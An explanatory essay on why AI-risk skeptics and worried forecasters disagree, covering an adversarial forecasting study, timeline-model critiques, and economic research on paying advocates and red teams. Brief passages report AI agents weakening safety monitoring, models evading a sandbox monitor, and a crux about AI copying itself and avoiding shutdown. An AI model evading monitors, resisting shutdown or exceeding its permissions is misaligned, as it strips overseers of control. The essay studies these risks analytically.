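The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that participants failed to agree because many had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and a couple of months spent discussing them alongside a dozen other questions might not be enough to absorb them. If so, giving skeptics more time and better opponents should have raised their estimates.

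### Eleven worried people and eleven skeptics

The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 people for each side. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasons well. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and other effective altruists had recommended them.

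For eight weeks, the two groups argued on an online forum and in one-to-one video calls, about 35 of which had a moderator. The organizers asked the two people in each call to summarize each other's views and then look for questions that might change their minds. The skeptics also read a long series of essays by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and most attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists. The median skeptic put in 80 hours, compared with 31 for the median worried participant.

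Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An event counted if it killed everyone, or if it kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| | Worried, start | Worried, end | Skeptics, start | Skeptics, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 25% | 20% | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Average | 28.4% | 23.8% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
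| Lowest | 4% | 2.4% | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% |
| Highest | 65% | 55% | 3% | 2% |

The skeptics' median rose slightly while their average fell, so they didn't clearly move in either direction. Among the worried participants, six lowered their estimates and none raised them, but only some of that change came from the discussions. Three of the six credited the unexpectedly strong response of politicians and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring.

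The medians were still 32% and 1% when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, so the very strict definition of catastrophe wasn't the main problem.

### What would change their minds

The participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view of the larger dispute. Most of the 250 had to have an answer by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes forecasting each of 33 of these questions, and about an hour on each of four more detailed ones.

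The best crux was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that leading models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down "in the wild". The median skeptic thought there was a 1% chance of this, and the median worried participant thought there was a 25% chance. If it happened, the median skeptic's estimate of catastrophe would rise tenfold, to 1%.

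Two participants, whom the study calls Blake and Yael, show how much this question would help. Blake, a skeptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points.

| | Blake's estimate | Yael's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| If evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Combining the two people's forecasts gives a 22% chance that evaluators will find the abilities:

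expected gap = 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

So learning the answer would narrow the gap by only about one point on average. On the logarithmic scale that Rosenberg and colleagues used, it would remove about 5% of the disagreement. If evaluators found the abilities, Blake and Yael would disagree more than before. The expected narrowing comes mostly from Yael becoming less worried if evaluators found nothing.

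No single question could have done much for the skeptics, for a reason that has nothing to do with stubbornness. A consistent forecaster's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is:

today's estimate = P(yes) × estimate if yes + P(no) × estimate if no

Someone who now puts the risk at 0.1% can consistently think there is at most a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. They must therefore think it unlikely that they will see evidence that would really alarm them.

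Popular topics were poor cruxes. Whether American economic growth would average 4% a year up to 2030 made no difference to the median person on either side. Ten of the 22 participants thought that a year of more than 15% world growth by 2070 would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect. Some saw such growth as a sign that people could control powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign that dangerous AI was close.

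The question that mattered most to each side by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median worried participant would lower their own to 6%, but seven of the nine skeptics who answered wouldn't change theirs. This is reasonable if each side expects its own people to respond to good evidence, but it also makes each group hard for outsiders to persuade.

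### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a longer period and more kinds of harm, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a severe drop in life satisfaction.

| When AI first causes such an outcome | Worried, median | Skeptics, median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
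| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within a thousand years | 60% | 70% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100%.)

Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 88% among the worried group and 90% among the skeptics. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans in 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the skeptics expected this in 2450. The skeptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to use powerful systems widely.

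The agreement is real but easy to overstate, because a forecast that people will be miserable in 2800 is very different from a forecast that everyone will be dead by 2100. The median forecast for AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100 was 12% in the worried group and 0.02% among the skeptics, a 600-fold difference. Still, several skeptics objected to the idea that they weren't worried. One said, "for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

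Much of the remaining gap came from where each side started. Skeptics tended to list the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while worried participants listed the things that would have to go right for it to survive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each list has four independent steps, each with a 50% chance. The skeptic gets about a 6% chance of extinction (0.5^4), and the worried participant gets about a 6% chance of survival. Arguing more about any one step would do little to settle which list to use. The skeptics also trusted past cases more than chains of theory, and one dismissed the worried side's scenarios with the words "See: Y2K".

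### Had the skeptics simply not engaged?

Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against this explanation "moderate" in their report's summary and "strong" in its conclusion. "Moderate" seems right. The skeptics worked for eighty hours, far more than the five minutes of reading in Field's survey, and each side summarized the other's arguments largely accurately. If skepticism came mainly from never having heard the case, some of these people should have changed their views a lot, but none did.

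But the organizers chose skeptics who had already spent months in a tournament and still put the risk below 1%. Anyone the arguments persuaded in 2022 couldn't have joined the skeptical side in 2023. The study therefore shows that more exposure does little to change the minds of people who have already heard the arguments and rejected them. It doesn't show that the same is true of skeptics in general. The worried side was also selected, since a foundation that took AI risk seriously helped pick people who could present that view well.

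Only 22 people participated, and they still spent little time on the subject compared with a career. A person can summarize an argument after 80 hours and still miss something that takes two years to see. Some participants on both sides thought the other side had misunderstood them.

Their forecasts were also unstable. Participants first spent ten minutes estimating the chance of existential catastrophe if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. The median among worried participants was 37%. After they spent about an hour on a similar question, the median was 17%, lower than their forecast if the incidents never happened. Nobody has shown that people can forecast accurately over such long periods.

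Adversarial collaborations also commonly end without either side giving in. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one said beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. The participants in the AI study don't look unusually stubborn by comparison.

### Who predicted AI better

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both groups had expected slower progress in AI than actually occurred, and the superforecasters had been further off, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

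| What AI achieved | Probability experts gave it | Probability superforecasters gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the ratios would favor the experts by about 65 to 1, but this overstates the evidence because the results aren't independent. A single mistake about how fast AI was improving would have affected all four. The evidence is probably closer in strength to one or two of these results.

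This counts against one of the skeptics' arguments, that 2100 is too soon for AI to be dangerous enough to kill everyone. It is much weaker evidence about whether such systems would want to, or whether people could stop them.

The two groups did about equally well across all the resolved questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* notes that both had been too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the experts' median forecast was $3.50 and the superforecasters' was $4.50. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that assumed current trends would continue.

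People who forecast more accurately weren't noticeably more or less worried about the long-term risks, so an outsider can't settle the dispute by following whoever has the better record so far. The accuracy scores also combined questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and carbon capture, so they aren't an ideal test of judgment about AI. Many more questions will have answers in 2030.

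### AI as a normal technology

The tournament's skeptics mostly answered other people's arguments. In April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, a long essay that set out a full alternative. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades and remained under human control.

Their argument depends on separating progress into stages. Researchers first invent a better method, then companies build products with it, and then people and organizations learn to use those products. The last stage is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked to suit it. A sudden jump in what AI can do in a laboratory therefore needn't make it suddenly more powerful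 in the world.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can use audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs to limit what AI systems are allowed to do, without having to give the systems perfect goals. They recommend making society more resilient instead of restricting powerful AI to a few companies, because they think restriction would concentrate power and create a single point of failure.

They made their view easier to test by predicting that AI wouldn't do much better than trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues later found, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This makes the prediction about persuasion seem less likely to hold, but doesn't refute it, because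 giving to charity isn't clearly against the donor's interests.

The most detailed reply came from the AI Futures Project, a group that expects AI to transform the world quickly. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by Scott Alexander and others at the project, argued that people were already adopting chatbots at work without waiting for their institutions to adapt. It also argued that AI able to do AI research could improve itself inside a company long before the wider economy caught up. This second argument seems to be the strongest objection, because slow adoption by hospitals and factories wouldn't hold back a company that uses its own systems.

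Members of the two camps then wrote an essay together, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They agreed that AI would be a fairly normal technology until it became generally as capable as people, and that a much stronger AI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They also agreed that nobody had solved alignment, that AI shouldn't yet control critical systems, and that companies should be more open about what they build. They still disagreed about whether such AI was likely to arrive soon.

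### The AI 2027 timeline model

"AI 2027" is a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, in which AI takes over AI research in 2027 and humanity may lose control soon afterwards. The project backed it with a statistical model of when AI would outperform the best human programmers. In June, a physicist who blogs as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* after working through the model's equations and code.

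One part of the model used the length of software tasks that AI could complete, measured by how long the same tasks take people. This length had been doubling every few months. The model gave considerable weight to the possibility that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes d months, all the later ones together can't take very long:

d + 0.9d + 0.81d + … = d ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10d

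If the first doubling takes five months, AI reaches tasks of any length within 50 months, so the starting point hardly matters. Suppose the target is a task that takes a person a month, or about 167 working hours.

| Length of task AI can do at the start | Months to target, steady doubling | Months to target, each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 37 | 27 |
| One second | 96 | 43 |

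An AI that starts out 3,600 times less capable arrives only 16 months later on the accelerating curve. Titotal argued that the data gave little support for that curve, that the curve fitted past progress badly, and that the model's treatment of the help AI already gave researchers was inconsistent with the forecasters' own views.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted several of these criticisms and corrected the model. But he defended some acceleration, arguing that for an AI to become able to do tasks of any length, the length it could handle would have to double faster and faster. The forecasters also argued that a rough model is better than a guess. Titotal did not object to rough models, but worried that people were basing life decisions on this one.

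In December 2025, the AI Futures Project released a new model that predicted the full automation of coding about three years later than its old model had. The project attributed the change mainly to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before then. The outsider titotal, who read the old model's code closely, had criticized that part of it and had found problems that many admiring readers missed.

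The critique was about the model's reliability, so it didn't show that progress would be slow. By late 2026, AI agents often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The critique also didn't address whether such systems would be dangerous.

### Late 2026

The crux about dangerous abilities remains open until the end of 2030, but some reported results bear on parts of it. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute wrote in December 2026 that recent models, when told to escape weak simulated sandboxes, more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. In October, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. Neither report concludes that a model could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down in the wild, which the question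 requires.

AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, sooner than either group in the 2022 tournament expected. The experts had predicted that AI would first win a gold medal in 2030, and the superforecasters had predicted 2035. This faster progress probably wouldn't have changed many minds about catastrophe, though. In the 2023 study, both groups said that even AI solving new mathematical problems by 2030 would make little difference to their estimates of the risk, and the median skeptic's estimate would rise only from 0.10% to 0.12%.

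It is harder to tell whether the skeptics have changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in the joint essay that a sufficiently powerful AI wouldn't be a normal technology, but they kept their main thesis. The Forecasting Research Institute announced a panel that would question experts repeatedly about AI progress, which should help track their opinions. The simplest way to test the 11 skeptics of 2023 would be to send them the same questions again, along with an account of what has happened since.

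Most of the money is still on the worried side. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, still funds research on AI risk, and AI companies and the British government now pay for much of it too. Narayanan and Kapoor work at a university, and Columbia's Knight First Amendment Institute published their essay. Titotal wrote as an independent blogger. The 2023 study, in which skeptics did the most organized work on AI risk described here, happened because a foundation that already took the danger seriously paid for it.

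## Paying or assigning someone to argue the other side

Anyone who wants a serious opposing case can pay skeptics to make one, as the foundation behind the 2023 AI study did, or assign a staff member to argue it. The purpose of such commissioned opposition is to find what is wrong with a risk assessment. Economists have studied how to pay for it, and psychologists have tested what happens when people argue a side because they were told to.

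### Why one investigator won't search both sides

Suppose a minister can tighten the rules on a chemical, loosen them or leave them alone. Evidence of harm favors tightening, and evidence of safety favors loosening. If both or neither turn up, the minister will leave the rules as they are. The minister could hire one investigator to look for both kinds of evidence, or two advocates to look for one kind each.

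Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates* (1999) argues for hiring two investigators, one for each side. It assumes that the client can't pay for evidence by contract, because nobody enforcing the contract could judge how good the evidence was. The client instead pays according to its decision, which everyone can see. A lone investigator who has found evidence of harm then gains nothing by also finding evidence of safety, because the two cancel out, the rules stay the same, and the investigator is paid no more than for finding nothing.

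Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, set out a version of the argument that is easy to work through. Call the chance that a search on one side finds evidence x, and the cost of the search K. The two searches are independent, pay can't be negative, and nobody can forge or hide evidence. An advocate wins only if their own search succeeds and the other one fails, which has a chance of x(1 − x). Searching is worthwhile if:

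reward × x(1 − x) ≥ K, so the lowest reward is K ÷ [x(1 − x)]

If x is 0.3 and K is $10,000, the reward is $10,000 ÷ 0.21, or about $47,600. Each advocate wins 21% of the time, so the client pays the pair $20,000 on average, which equals the cost of their two searches.

Now suppose one investigator plans both searches in advance and gets a reward if the rules change in either direction. Exactly one search succeeds 42% of the time. But the investigator could do only one search and still change the rules 30% of the time, so the second search adds just 12 percentage points:

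reward × [2x(1 − x) − x] ≥ K, so the lowest reward is K ÷ [x(1 − 2x)]

That comes to about $83,300, and the client pays $35,000 on average for $20,000 of work.

| Chance that a search finds evidence | Reward per advocate | Average cost of two advocates | Reward for one investigator | Average cost of one investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $111,100 | $20,000 | $125,000 | $22,500 |
| 30% | $47,600 | $20,000 | $83,300 | $35,000 |
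| 40% | $41,700 | $20,000 | $125,000 | $60,000 |
| 50% | $40,000 | $20,000 | None works | – |

At 50%, doing both searches changes the rules half the time, the same as doing only one, so no reward can make the second search worthwhile.

An investigator who sees the first result before starting the second search is even harder to motivate. If they find evidence of harm in the first search, they will skip the second. The client could offer a larger reward for leaving the rules alone, but then an investigator who found nothing in the first search would skip the second instead. No reward based only on the decision fixes both problems.

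People seem to respond to this conflict. In a laboratory experiment, Hoppe and Kusterer (2011, *Conflicting tasks and moral hazard*) set up two tasks in which effort on one made success on the other less likely. One person in charge of both tasks put effort into both significantly less often than two people with one task each. The experiment did not test whether two advocates would find out more about a real danger.

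The numbers also depend on the client being unable to pay for evidence directly. A client who could would offer K ÷ x, about $33,300, for each piece of evidence on either side. One investigator would then do both searches for an average of $20,000, the same cost as using two advocates.

Kim (2014), in *Partisan Advocates*, also considers contracts that depend on the information people provide, and finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents. One reason is that a partisan already wants to win. If winning is worth $20,000 to an advocate, a $27,600 bonus gives that advocate the same incentive as a $47,600 bonus would give an impartial agent. A funder should therefore be able to hire a convinced skeptic for less than a neutral contractor, at least if the skeptic cares how the decision turns out.

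### Letting one side go first

Advocates cost more when a search takes time and one side can see the other's progress. Suppose there is a 60% chance that evidence exists for each side, and a month's work finds existing evidence half the time. An advocate has a 30% chance of finding evidence in the first month. If the first month fails, the chance in the second drops to about 21%, because the failure makes it less likely that the evidence exists.

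If both advocates start together and one finds evidence in the first month, the other can no longer win and can at best force a draw, which leaves the rules unchanged. To keep that advocate working, the client has to pay for draws too, and then pay twice as much for a win so that advocates still try to win. At $10,000 a month, the client must pay about $46,700 for a draw and $93,300 for a win, according to the formulas of Beniers and colleagues. Each advocate then receives an average of $46,700 for work that costs them an average of $17,000.

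The client does much better by letting one side finish before the other starts. The client then offers the second advocate a bonus for a draw if the first has found something, and for a win if not. Average pay per advocate falls to about $21,000, but the job takes four months instead of two. European governments set budgets in a similar order. Spending ministries argue for more money, and then the finance ministry looks for reasons to cut it.

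This helps a funder when only worried researchers have studied a risk in depth, because those researchers have often already done their search and published their case. The funder only needs to hire someone to answer it, and that person can read the whole case before choosing where to look.

### Evidence that people already have

Opposed interests also help bring out hidden evidence. In 1986, the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied people who can hide what they know but can't falsify it. A shrewd client treats their silence as a sign of bad news, but a less shrewd one learns only what they choose to reveal. The less shrewd client is therefore better off hearing from parties who want opposite things, because one side may want to reveal what the other wants to hide.

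Paying or assigning someone to argue the other side works well when a company has unpublished, unfavorable trial results and a rival has a copy, but not when nobody has done the research.

The client also needs to be able to trust the reports. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) examines two equally informed people with opposite interests who can misreport what they know, but face a larger penalty for a bigger lie. If the penalty is high enough to deter lying, the client can rely on them and always choose correctly. Otherwise, they may give conflicting advice and the client may choose wrongly. Exaggerating is riskier when others can check the claim, such as a count of pollen grains on a leaf. An advocate who inflates a guess about the year 2100 runs little risk.

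In *Eliciting Information from Opposing Factions* (2022), the client can sometimes learn from both sides without shared interests or payments. Each side must know something the other can't predict, and what one side's information means for the decision must depend on what the other side knows. For example, one faction may know whether a planning rule would make a city denser, while the other knows whether greater density would be good for the city. Neither can tell which lie would help without knowing what the other will report. Disputes about a danger are seldom like this, because claiming that the danger is greater than people think nearly always helps the same side.

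### An adviser who disagrees

A client may not need to offer bonuses if the adviser wants strongly enough to change the client's mind. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2007) study an adviser who wants the same thing as the client but starts with different beliefs. The adviser decides how hard to look for evidence, and can hide evidence but can't fake it.

Suppose the client thinks the right amount to spend on a precaution is $10 million and the adviser thinks it is $2 million. Both agree that a study would deserve three times the weight of their starting beliefs. If the study points to $6 million:

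client's new view = 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 10 = $7 million

adviser's new view = 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = $5 million

The gap shrinks from $8 million to $2 million, and the adviser is glad to report the study. They were willing to work for it because they expected a result like this. An adviser who agreed with the client from the start would expect to gain much less from the effort.

If the study instead points to $11 million, reporting it would move the client to $10.75 million, while the adviser would now think $8.75 million is right. The adviser would therefore rather keep quiet and leave the client near $10 million. But the client knows this might happen and is suspicious of silence, so it spends perhaps $10.3 million when no evidence arrives. This gives the adviser a second reason to work, because an adviser who honestly finds nothing will face the same suspicion.

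An adviser who disagrees with the client works harder and hides more. Che and Kartik prove that some disagreement is better than none, because a very small disagreement makes the adviser work noticeably harder but hide almost nothing. The proof doesn't show how much disagreement is best in a real case. An adviser who puts a risk at one in a billion may be a worse choice than one who puts it at a tenth of the client's figure, because the first would want to withhold more findings.

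An adviser has this reason to look for new evidence only if their beliefs differ from the client's. An adviser who shares the client's beliefs but wants to spend less doesn't expect new evidence, on average, to favor spending less. Like a hired advocate without a bonus, they don't have this reason to look for it.

The client should also keep control of the decision. Che and Kartik find that an adviser who makes the decision loses both reasons to work, because the adviser no longer has to persuade the client or avoid suspicion. A foundation that gives a skeptic a budget to spend freely may therefore get less research than one that keeps control of the budget and promises to listen to the skeptic.

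Funders can get a similar effect by announcing that a precaution will go ahead unless someone shows a specific flaw in the case for it. This gives skeptics who dislike the precaution a reason to look for one. But if the standard is so strict that no realistic evidence would meet it, they won't bother.

### When a second expert reduces the first one's effort

*Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017) shows that hearing from more experts, even opposed ones, can leave a client worse off, because each expert may do less work when there are others.

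Suppose an expert wants the client to believe that a danger is real and could find evidence that would raise the client's estimate to 80%. If the expert reports nothing, the client becomes suspicious and lowers the estimate to 40%. Showing the evidence therefore makes a difference of 40 percentage points. Now suppose the client also consults a second expert. If the first expert reports nothing, they still think 40% is too low and expect the second report to raise it, perhaps to 55% on average. If they show the evidence, they have no reason to expect the second report to move the client's estimate from 80% in either direction. Showing the evidence now makes an expected difference of only 25 points, so the first expert won't work as hard to find it.

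This happens even if the second expert is on the opposite side, and the client can end up better informed by one biased expert than by several. Kartik and colleagues assume that experts care only about what the client believes and pay for their own research. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, however, the client can offset this effect by paying more. In the chemical example, an advocate must be paid $33,300 to search without an opponent and $47,600 with one.

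The effect probably matters little when a funder is hiring the first full-time skeptic, but it is a stronger reason not to hire five skeptical teams to answer the same question.

A second expert can affect honesty as well as effort. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019), a second expert makes the first reveal more when hiding information costs money, and less when revealing it does. In the second case, the client can end up worse off. The paper's example of a cost of hiding is Honda, which US regulators fined $70 million in January 2015 for failing to report hundreds of claims of death and injury. A funder could apply this by making contractors register every study in advance, refusing to pay for unreported ones, and covering the cost of publication.

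One side may also have far more at stake. In *Searching for evidence*, Gössl, Kusterer and Wambach (2019) consider a company that will make a fortune if a merger goes through and officials who gain little more than better career prospects if it doesn't. If the list of questions is long, the officials may stop searching because the company will investigate all of them.

Reducing the number of questions can help. Suppose each side has a 30% chance of having evidence to find on each question, every search costs $10,000, and the company investigates everything and wins ties. Officials will investigate all three questions only if a win is worth at least about $92,000 to them. With two questions, about $71,000 is enough. Officials who value a win at $80,000 would therefore investigate everything if there were two questions, but not if there were three. Dropping the third question means the judge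 learns nothing about it, but gets a more balanced search on the other two. A skeptic with a year's funding and a large literature to examine is in much the same position as these officials, and would probably do better with two or three agreed cruxes than with the whole dispute.

### Devil's advocates in experiments

Organizations often ask someone already in the discussion to object instead of hiring someone to do it. This role is called "devil's advocate," after a Catholic official whose job was to argue against proposed saints.

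In 1990, the management researcher Charles Schwenk combined the results of laboratory experiments on this method. People who received an expert's recommendation along with a critique of it generally made better decisions than people who received only the recommendation. The experiments also tested dialectical inquiry, in which someone builds a complete rival plan on opposite assumptions and the two sides debate. This takes more work, but its advantage over unchallenged advice was less clear.

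The critique in such experiments came from someone playing a part. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, and her colleagues tested whether that matters by comparing groups that contained a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone was assigned to dissent. Sincere dissent led the others to think of more and better solutions than any of three versions of the assigned role did. This was true even when the devil's advocate believed what they were arguing but everyone knew they had also been assigned to argue it. In a related experiment, listening to a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

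The two sets of results are compatible because Schwenk compared an assigned critic with no critic, while Nemeth compared one with a sincere critic. An assigned critic could easily be better than none and worse than a sincere one. Che and Kartik's argument also suggests that a sincere critic would do better, because someone playing a part doesn't expect the evidence to prove them right and so has less reason to look for it. However, the exercises behind these results were short, and none tested whether dissent makes people more accurate about a rare danger over months of research.

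This gives funders a reason to look for a real skeptic before asking a worried researcher to imitate one. The worried researcher's one advantage is already knowing the literature, which a skeptic may need months to learn.

### Offices and red teams

Governments have tried to make arguing the other side a permanent job. Israel's military intelligence service had judged war unlikely before Egypt and Syria attacked in October 1973. It had relied too heavily on a belief that Egypt wouldn't attack until it had better long-range weapons. Afterwards, the service set up a small office whose officers write papers arguing against the service's assessments. The papers go directly to the head of military intelligence and to senior decision makers, so the analysts they criticize can't block them.

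The office still existed in October 2023, when Hamas's attack took Israel by surprise again. We can't tell from one failure how often the office had prevented others, because nobody hears about the surprises it prevents. But direct access to leaders doesn't guarantee that they will act on an objection, and it doesn't help if the office never thinks of the right objection.

People may also start to ignore a permanent critic. Suppose one in ten assessments has a serious flaw. If the office objects to every flawed assessment but also to 90% of the sound ones, an objection raises the chance of a flaw only from 10% to 11%. If it objects to 80% of the flawed ones and 20% of the sound ones, an objection raises the chance to 31%. An office that has to object to everything should therefore say which objections it believes.

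A red team has a similar job, attacking a plan, estimate or argument, though often only for a single case. In 2011, Michael Leiter, the director of the US National Counterterrorism Center, had a red team review the evidence that Osama bin Laden was living in a house in Pakistan. Some CIA analysts were more than 90% sure he was there, while the red team's lowest estimate was about 40%. He was there, so the CIA analysts were closer to the truth, though we can't judge anyone's estimates well from a single outcome. The review was still useful because it let officials ask whether a raid would be worth the risk even if the chance was only 40%.

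There is little evidence on whether red teams generally help. In 2016, RAND reported that US intelligence agencies didn't systematically evaluate the structured techniques they taught analysts, which include devil's advocacy and red teams. In RAND's pilot study, intelligence reports that used such techniques generally considered a broader range of possible outcomes than other reports, though that doesn't necessarily make them more accurate.

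A related technique is to list every explanation and score each piece of evidence against all of them. In 2018, the psychologist David Mandel and colleagues studied British intelligence analysts, some of whom had been trained in this technique, and found that the training didn't make their judgments more accurate. The technique isn't the same as having an opponent, but the result suggests that a procedure can seem sensible and still not work.

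Who picks the team also matters a lot. Critics have accused the CIA's Team B, which reassessed Soviet forces in 1976, of starting from the answer its sponsors wanted. The US government's 2025 climate working group has faced the same criticism.

### Dangers that may never show themselves

Rare catastrophes break several of the assumptions behind these models. *Buying Opinions* (2022) assumes in its main analysis that the client can make payment depend on what turns out to be true. This works for a forecast of next year's harvest, but a catastrophe with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year will probably not happen during the contract, even if the estimate is far too low.

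A standard way to pay for honest forecasts is to start with a fixed sum and deduct a penalty for error. Suppose the sum is $1 million, and the penalty is $1 million multiplied by the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true risk is 0.1% and a forecaster says 1%, the average loss from the mistake is:

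$1,000,000 × (0.01 − 0.001)² = $81

The forecast is ten times too high, but nobody would spend $10,000 on research to save $81. If the catastrophe is human extinction, nobody will be left to settle the account either.

Paying advocates according to the client's decision avoids the wait, since the client decides now. But it rewards whatever persuades the client, and Dewatripont and Tirole's result relies on evidence that nobody can fake. When most of the evidence is arguments about future systems or events, an advocate can oversell without forging anything. The client also saves money by refusing to be persuaded, so someone else should probably judge who won.

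The rewards also become awkwardly large. If a search has only a 1% chance of finding something decisive, each advocate needs about $1.01 million for a win, and a single investigator needs about $1.02 million. One person would hardly ever find evidence for both sides, so the problem of evidence canceling out almost disappears. Dewatripont and Tirole's argument therefore gives little reason to prefer two advocates here, and the case for hiring a skeptic has to rest on the skeptic looking in places that worried researchers don't.

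The client doesn't know the chance of success. A client who guesses 30% will offer $47,600. If the real chance is 10% on each side, that offer is worth about $4,300 on average, and a sensible skeptic will turn it down because the search costs $10,000.

*Brave New Data* (2026) models a related problem. Evidence for the less likely possibility changes the decision whenever someone finds it, but experts have little incentive to look for something they probably won't find. If everyone is fairly sure that a danger is real, proof that it isn't would be very valuable, but very few people would risk a year's income looking for it. The client can offer a larger bonus for that kind of proof, or reward only one kind of proof. Under the best contract in the model, an expert who finds no proof is paid nothing.

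Paying skeptics only if they find a fatal objection would be a poor way to hire them for a rare danger. If a capable skeptic finds no fatal objection, that is also evidence, and the client should want to hear about it. This arrangement would also tempt skeptics to present a minor objection as a fatal one.

A client can pay for the work instead. *Contracting for Information* (2026) describes a contract in which the client lists experiments with a price for each and pays the researcher for running one, whatever it shows. For nuclear winter, the list might include measuring the soot from burning rooms. The client only has to check that the researcher ran the test properly, which is possible even if there is never a nuclear war. Such a contract can't set a price for an objection nobody has thought of, so the client would need another way to pay for those, such as a prize.

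## Paid reviews, prizes and joint tests

Several funders have paid for criticism of their own views and published it. Some chose the reviewers, and others offered prizes to anyone with a good objection. The funders rarely changed their minds about anything major, partly because many of the criticisms were about questions whose answers nobody could check.

### Reviews of Carlsmith's report

In 2021, Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, drafted a report called "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?" Carlsmith divided the danger into six steps that would all have to happen by 2070, estimated the chance of each one assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied:

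0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the draft and published the reviews of those who agreed, with some responses from Carlsmith. Several of the 12 public reviewers already worked on AI risk, but the group's overall estimates still ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The median was about 3%, with seven estimates below Carlsmith's 5% and five above it.

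The table compares Carlsmith with two of these reviewers, the philosopher David Thorstad and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project. It also includes a group of superforecasters who reviewed the report afterwards.

| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Thorstad | Kokotajlo | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans and acts strategically | 65% | 75% | 77% | 80% |
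| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 0.1% | 75% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 90% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 0.5% | 95% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 98% | 40% |
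| Overall estimate | 5% | 0.00002% | 65% | 1% |

Thorstad thought the technology more likely than Carlsmith did. They disagreed mostly about whether safe systems would be much harder to build and whether a failure would grow until people lost control for good. Those two steps alone make Thorstad's estimate 32,000 times lower. More research on when the technology will arrive would therefore do little to narrow the gap.

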